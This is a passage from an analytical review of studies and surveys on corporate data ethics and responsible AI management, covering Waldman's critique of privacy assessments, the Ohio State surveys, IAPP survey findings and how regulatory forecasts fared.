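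In an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, Waldman described how some companies handled privacy impact assessments, which are supposed to identify how a product could harm people's privacy. Two companies had reduced the assessment to a small chart on engineers' desks, and one of them told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box (Solove, in *Ari Waldman Interview*). A third company's privacy team produced many reports and reviews, but nearly all of them dealt with consent buttons and the wording of privacy policies.

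Waldman also objected that privacy staff described these assessments as a way to find risks to the company, such as lawsuits, when the purpose was to find risks to consumers. The Ohio State study treats a company's concern for itself as the reason it protects other people, while Waldman uses the same concern to explain why warnings about harm to consumers had trouble reaching senior managers. Both can be right, depending on how likely outsiders are to notice the harm.

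Waldman's study has limits too. It covers only privacy at technology companies, so it leaves out hospitals, insurers, and the other harms that data ethics officers were supposed to handle. An earlier study by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached more favorable conclusions about chief privacy officers. Waldman's observations are still relevant here because most of the companies in the Ohio State study had put their privacy offices in charge of data ethics.

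### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Ohio State team saw early forms of structures that have since spread. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, if anyone tested for fairness, it was typically an employee who cared about it and acted on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, oversight committees drawn from several departments, and regular testing. Some companies count good documentation toward an employee's performance targets.

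More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies gave governance work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff were short of time and colleagues, and some feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. A few studies of regulated fields such as finance and healthcare found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Regulation may well lead companies to set up procedures, in line with the Ohio State hypothesis, but those procedures may not work.

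McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, for which they interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose organizations used AI in their core business. Three mentioned new AI councils or steering committees. Ten said that departments worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Ten also said they had to trust that outside suppliers complied with the rules, so the checks on business partners that some Ohio State interviewees wanted were still far from routine. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and none of the 15 was a machine learning engineer.

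Most of this evidence still comes from people describing their own workplaces. Of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry (watching people at work and questioning them) and two ran controlled experiments. The research shows fairly clearly that companies have more ethics staff and procedures than they did in 2019, but it provides much less evidence about whether their products do less harm.

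### Whether internal ethics work is symbolic

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argued that companies and others were mistaking training sessions, audits and paper trails for real protection. When Waldman called such systems "window dressing" in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), the privacy lawyer Al Gidari replied that internal assessments work well, because if they fail "people go to jail, employees get fired, companies get prosecuted". That is a reasonable defense of programs that enforce a law, but it gives little support to data ethics as the Ohio State study defines it, because data ethics concerns standards that the law does not impose and that nobody is jailed for ignoring.

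Hirsch and colleagues defend internal ethics work as a complement to law. They welcome new AI laws, but argue that legislation can never cover everything in such a fast-changing field and depends on companies to govern themselves responsibly. Waldman sees that dependence as the weak point. The General Data Protection Regulation relies on companies to assess their own products, and some met that duty with the charts on the engineers' desks. He told Solove that no internal program could provide real accountability, and that regulators should look inside companies and judge them by their products. Solove, who runs a privacy training business, thinks such programs are generally good but accepts that they have serious shortcomings.

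Waldman's evidence is stronger on what happens to a procedure once it reaches the engineers, because he saw it firsthand. But evidence from a few companies can't support his conclusion that no internal program could ever work. He had no comparable companies without privacy staff, whose products might have been worse. Microsoft's committee also led the company to give up sales, an effect that outsiders could see.

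The defense is most convincing where ethics staff can use the law to persuade managers. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often used existing or expected regulation to get managers to pay for their work. A committee has a fair chance of changing what the company builds if it can stop a project and the company expects a regulator to ask about it. If the committee can only advise and nobody outside the company will ever check, Waldman's description is probably closer to the truth.

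## What the surveys measured and how they compare with the interviews

The 23 interviews showed how particular companies handled data ethics, but not how common any practice was. Hirsch and colleagues then tried to measure that with an online survey. They call the survey exploratory, and each of its questions about company structures received only 27 to 29 answers.

### Harms and gaps in the law

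Respondents rated how much attention companies gave to seven harms. For privacy, 80 percent answered "a great deal". Nearly half said the same of discrimination, of predictions that treat customers or employees unfairly, and of systems too opaque to hold anyone accountable. Slightly fewer said so of errors. More than 60 percent considered manipulation relevant, but respondents most often said it received only some attention. The authors found this surprising, given how prominent the Cambridge Analytica affair had been.

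Worker displacement came last, and most respondents put it in the lowest category, which covered both harms that were not relevant and harms that had not received attention. A company whose software replaced nobody would have chosen the same answer as one that ignored its own job losses. Hirsch and colleagues take the result to mean that respondents saw displacement as essentially irrelevant, but it could also mean that their companies had given it no attention.

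Respondents also said whether current law addressed each harm clearly, ambiguously or not at all. Discrimination was the harm they most often considered clearly addressed, though more than 40 percent called the law on it ambiguous. They tended to see the law on privacy and manipulation as ambiguous. Many said the law did not address opacity, errors or, especially, displacement.

Companies' attention to a harm therefore did not depend only on whether a law covered it. Many respondents thought no law dealt with opaque systems, yet nearly half said companies gave these systems a great deal of attention. This fits the study's claim that some companies were going beyond compliance. Job displacement also fell outside the law but received almost no attention. One possible reason is that customers are more likely to object to a decision nobody can explain than to a job lost elsewhere. Another is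 that the survey went to people who worked on privacy and data, while other departments dealt with layoffs.

### Who was responsible

Hirsch and colleagues published their results on company structures as percentages. The table below gives the small numbers of companies these represent, with a 95 percent interval for each result. The interval is the range of true figures reasonably consistent with the result if the respondents had been a random sample. The intervals use the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

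| Arrangement | Companies | Percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief privacy officer | 26 of 29 | 89.7% | 74% to 96% |
| Chief data ethics officer | 5 of 29 | 17.2% | 8% to 35% |
| Formal review by a committee or similar body | 9 of 27 | 33.3% | 19% to 52% |
| Only informal review, or no process | 11 of 27 | 40.7% | 25% to 59% |
| Outside advisory committee | 3 of 27 | 11.1% | 4% to 28% |

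The respondents were not a random sample, so these intervals understate the real uncertainty, and the figures for officers and committees are probably too high.

Some differences are still large enough to trust, at least for companies like these. Chief privacy officers were much more common than chief data ethics officers, and the two intervals are far apart. The gap between data ethics officers and outside committees, however, is only two companies.

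When the researchers asked who was primarily responsible for the ethical risks of analytics, nine of 28 respondents named a privacy officer and nine named a legal or compliance executive. Four named a data ethics officer, and three said nobody in particular was. More than half of the people in charge had a background in law or compliance.

### Policies and outside pressure

In industries that had faced critical media coverage over data ethics, more than 75 percent of companies had a policy for managing the risks of big data, compared with 40 percent in other industries. Such policies were also more common in industries that had faced pressure from advocacy groups, or from employees or investors. None of these differences was statistically significant.

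The book does not give the number of companies in each group. If the 40 percent was four companies out of ten, two more companies with policies would have raised it to 60 percent.

Hirsch and colleagues also compared the dates of media pressure and company policies. About half of the respondents said that media pressure on their industry began between 2015 and 2019, and almost three-quarters of these companies adopted their policies between 2016 and 2019. The researchers conclude that pressure and policies grew at about the same time, but they do not claim that one caused the other. Large consumer companies may both attract more journalists and employ more people who write policies. Managers who wrote a policy may also be more likely to remember the bad press that helped justify it.

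Companies with a policy were also more likely to expect new state regulation. That fits what interviewees said about preparing for future laws, but people who write policies probably follow legislation more closely than other managers do.

### Where the interviews and the survey agree

In both the interviews and the survey, people in these jobs considered existing law inadequate. Interviewees explained why, mainly by describing how consent fails when a company combines data from many sources. The survey also showed that respondents saw larger gaps in the law for some harms than for others.

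The surveys and interviews also both showed that data ethics officers were rare and that privacy and legal staff did most of the data ethics work. About one in five companies in the interview sample had recently created a data ethics post or a similar role, close to the survey's 17.2 percent.

The same harms came up in the interviews and the survey, a consistency that Hirsch and colleagues emphasize, but the order was different. Bias was at or near the top of the interviewees' concerns, while privacy was far ahead of bias in the survey. This may be partly because the survey went out through organizations that deal with privacy. Interviewees with an hour to talk may also have dwelt on the problem that is hardest to solve, even if their companies spent more time on privacy.

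### Where they differ

Most of the companies interviewed used a data ethics committee, but only a third of the survey respondents reported formal review by one. The researchers chose interviewees for their prominence in the field, so committees were probably less common at other companies. The survey's wording may also have lowered its figure, because respondents chose a single description of how their company identified ethical risks. At a company where junior staff screened every project and a committee saw only the hardest cases, a manager could reasonably have chosen informal review.

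The results on ethical principles also seem to conflict. Many survey respondents said that published frameworks had shaped their company's policy, and many knew of colleagues who had seen particular documents. But few company interviewees mentioned formal principles when explaining how their companies made decisions. Both results can be true, because a manager may consult principles when writing a policy but use an informal test for a difficult project, such as asking what a customer's grandmother would think.

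The survey also set a low bar for familiarity by asking whether anyone in the company had seen each of five documents. Three of the five came from organizations that had distributed the survey to their own members, so many companies were likely to have seen them. Respondents' training suggests they had little background in applying such principles. Of the 22 who answered a question about their training, 12 had a law degree, six had received ethics training from outside the company, and one had a degree in ethics.

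The third difference concerns companies that sell to other businesses. One interviewee had said that corporate customers examine a supplier's data practices much more closely than consumers do, which would give these companies a strong reason to adopt a policy. In the survey, they were less likely to have one than companies that sold to consumers, but the p-value was 0.21, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

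Hirsch and colleagues take this to suggest that reputation among business partners may not be a common motive. The result is too weak to show that. The question was also about policies rather than motives, and a supplier can put its promises about data in contracts without having a separate analytics policy. The interviewee's account may be accurate for that company but unusual among others.

### The 2023 survey

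The same Ohio State program surveyed companies again from February to July 2023, this time about "responsible AI management", with funding from the technology company Cisco. Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz reported the results in *Responsible AI Management*. The results are based on 75 completed or nearly completed responses, most of them from companies with at least 1,000 employees.

The researchers asked companies about 14 activities. Ninety-four percent tracked new laws, and 69 percent had identified the main ways their AI might harm customers or others. Fifty-nine percent had adopted ethical principles, and 56 percent had an internal committee. Fewer had taken steps that would show whether these efforts worked. A quarter measured their own performance in responsible AI, 19 percent considered it when they evaluated employees, and 13 percent had an outside advisory board.

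Companies had also done less than respondents thought they should. Nearly 90 percent agreed that companies should invest meaningfully in the work, but only 29 percent said their own company had put it into practice to a large or very large extent. Almost two-thirds said their company made ethical judgments about AI ad hoc, which is close to the reliance on intuition that the earlier interviewees described.

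Respondents rated how much value responsible AI management created in six areas. Product quality had the highest average rating, followed by competitive advantage, trustworthiness and lower legal risk. "We did not expect" that result, Hirsch said in *Responsible AI practices help companies create value* (Grabmeier, 2024). The survey had no question about how responsible AI management improved products. Hirsch's tentative explanation came from the earlier interviews, in which people said that clear rules let employees innovate with more confidence.

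The ratings are opinions about value, and the selection of respondents probably made the ratings more favorable. The survey was meant only for people who knew about their company's program and could put a value on it. People who doubted that the program achieved anything had less reason to spend 20 minutes describing its benefits. No respondent said the program had no value. Yet 14 percent described their company's program as nonexistent, and the published breakdown includes value ratings from this group. Some people were apparently rating the idea of responsible AI management, or scattered efforts that they did not consider a program.

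Product quality may also have come first because of how managers describe ethics work to colleagues. One manager in the earlier interviews presented ethics reviews as product improvement because the word "ethics" made colleagues defensive. If other managers do the same, they may have repeated that argument in the survey. The argument may be correct, but testing it would require records of defects or customer complaints from before and after a company started the work.

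The 2023 report also links particular activities to particular benefits. For example, respondents whose companies required suppliers to follow their AI policies gave higher ratings for trustworthiness. The 14 activities and six kinds of benefit form 84 pairs. At the 90 percent confidence level the researchers used, about eight of these would appear significant by chance even if no activity were related to any benefit. The researchers also required a large difference and a fairly strong correlation, which would exclude some false results. They say the sample is too small for definite conclusions.

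The 2023 survey somewhat supports the earlier suggestion about business partners. Respondents thought responsible AI management helped their reputation more with regulators and consumers than with business partners.

### Why the two surveys do not show a trend

The share of companies reporting a committee was 33 percent in the first survey and 56 percent in the second, about three years later, but the two surveys asked about committees differently. The first asked about identifying risks and listed a committee as one of several alternative answers. The second let respondents report a committee along with any of the other 13 activities. This change could have raised the figure even if no company had created a committee.

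The two surveys also had different respondents. The first went to 246 member companies, and each company received one link. For the second, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) emailed 35,000 newsletter recipients in the United States, and the researchers also recruited through three other organizations and LinkedIn. Two people could therefore have answered the second survey for the same company. The second survey excluded companies that did not use AI, and it asked about "AI" where the first had asked about "big data analytics".

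The figures for specialist officers are even less comparable. In the first survey, 17.2 percent of respondents said their company had a chief data ethics officer. In the second, about 28 percent chose a title such as AI ethics officer or responsible AI manager, but the question applied only to companies that had already assigned the work to someone. Hirsch and colleagues nevertheless take the result to mean that more than a quarter of responding companies had created such a post. The published percentages are consistent with 36 answers, which would mean that about ten respondents reported one.

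Grabmeier adds that the survey took place just before the rapid growth of generative AI. ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, so respondents knew about it, but few companies would have had time to build a program around it.

### How the forecasts turned out

In the first survey, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that new regulation of big data analytics would arrive within five years, or by around January 2025. Almost 70 percent expected state regulation and almost 50 percent expected federal regulation. The interviewees had been somewhat more certain that regulation was coming.

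The forecast of state regulation was correct, but it was an easy one, since a single law for one industry in one state would fulfill it. By August 2023, when Hirsch and colleagues finished their book, Colorado had passed a law against unfair algorithmic discrimination in insurance. New York City had also begun to require independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, although a city law is not strictly state regulation.

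More than 20 states now also have comprehensive privacy laws, according to Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* Some of these laws regulate analytics directly. Virginia's, for example, lets people opt out of profiling that companies use for decisions about loans or housing.

The federal forecast was less accurate. Congress considered several bills on algorithms, including the Algorithmic Accountability Act and a broad privacy bill with a section on civil rights and algorithms, but had passed neither when the five years ended. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, which a respondent might have counted as regulation, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hirsch and colleagues credit the respondents with foreseeing that states would act before Congress. More respondents did expect state action than federal action, but the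 survey had no question about which would come first.

The Ohio State study also forecast that more companies would set up data ethics committees, and this has probably happened. In a survey that the IAPP conducted in spring 2024, 39 percent of organizations had an AI governance committee, according to the *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* (2025). That is lower than the 56 percent in the Ohio State survey a year earlier, but the IAPP's respondents came from 45 countries and included organizations that did not use AI. Better evidence comes from the review by Deng and colleagues, which found that committees have become a regular feature of recent research on AI governance. How fast committees have spread remains unknown.

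Hirsch and colleagues also thought that the work was turning from a compliance function into part of business strategy. The evidence on this is mixed. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) analyzed the IAPP survey of more than 670 people. Seventy-seven percent of their organizations were working on AI governance, and 47 percent of respondents counted it among their organization's top five strategic priorities. But half of the staff who did the work belonged to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and AI governance departments reported to the general counsel or head of legal (23 percent) more often than to the chief executive (17 percent).

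Job advertisements also suggest that companies are adding AI to existing privacy jobs. Yener and colleagues collected 1,143 US advertisements for privacy-related posts in the summer of 2025, and 51 percent mentioned AI. Only 68 job titles, about 6 percent, included "AI". Some of these added it to a familiar title, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". The researchers searched for privacy titles, so they could have missed an emerging, separate profession of AI governance specialists. An advertisement may also mention AI without making clear how much of the job involves governing it.

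Privacy offices may not have gained the staff to match. In its 2026 survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide, ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and security, found a median privacy team of five people, down from eight a year earlier. Part of that drop could reflect a different mix of respondents. If the drop is real, privacy offices are still doing the ethics work that the Ohio State team found them doing, but with fewer people.

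The last forecast was that within five to ten years more US companies would include data ethics in their social responsibility programs and public reports. The book was finished in August 2023, so that period ends between 2028 and 2033, and it is too early to judge the forecast. Companies will need better measures to report more than lists of policies and committees. In the IAPP survey, 61 percent of respondents said a lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on AI governance.
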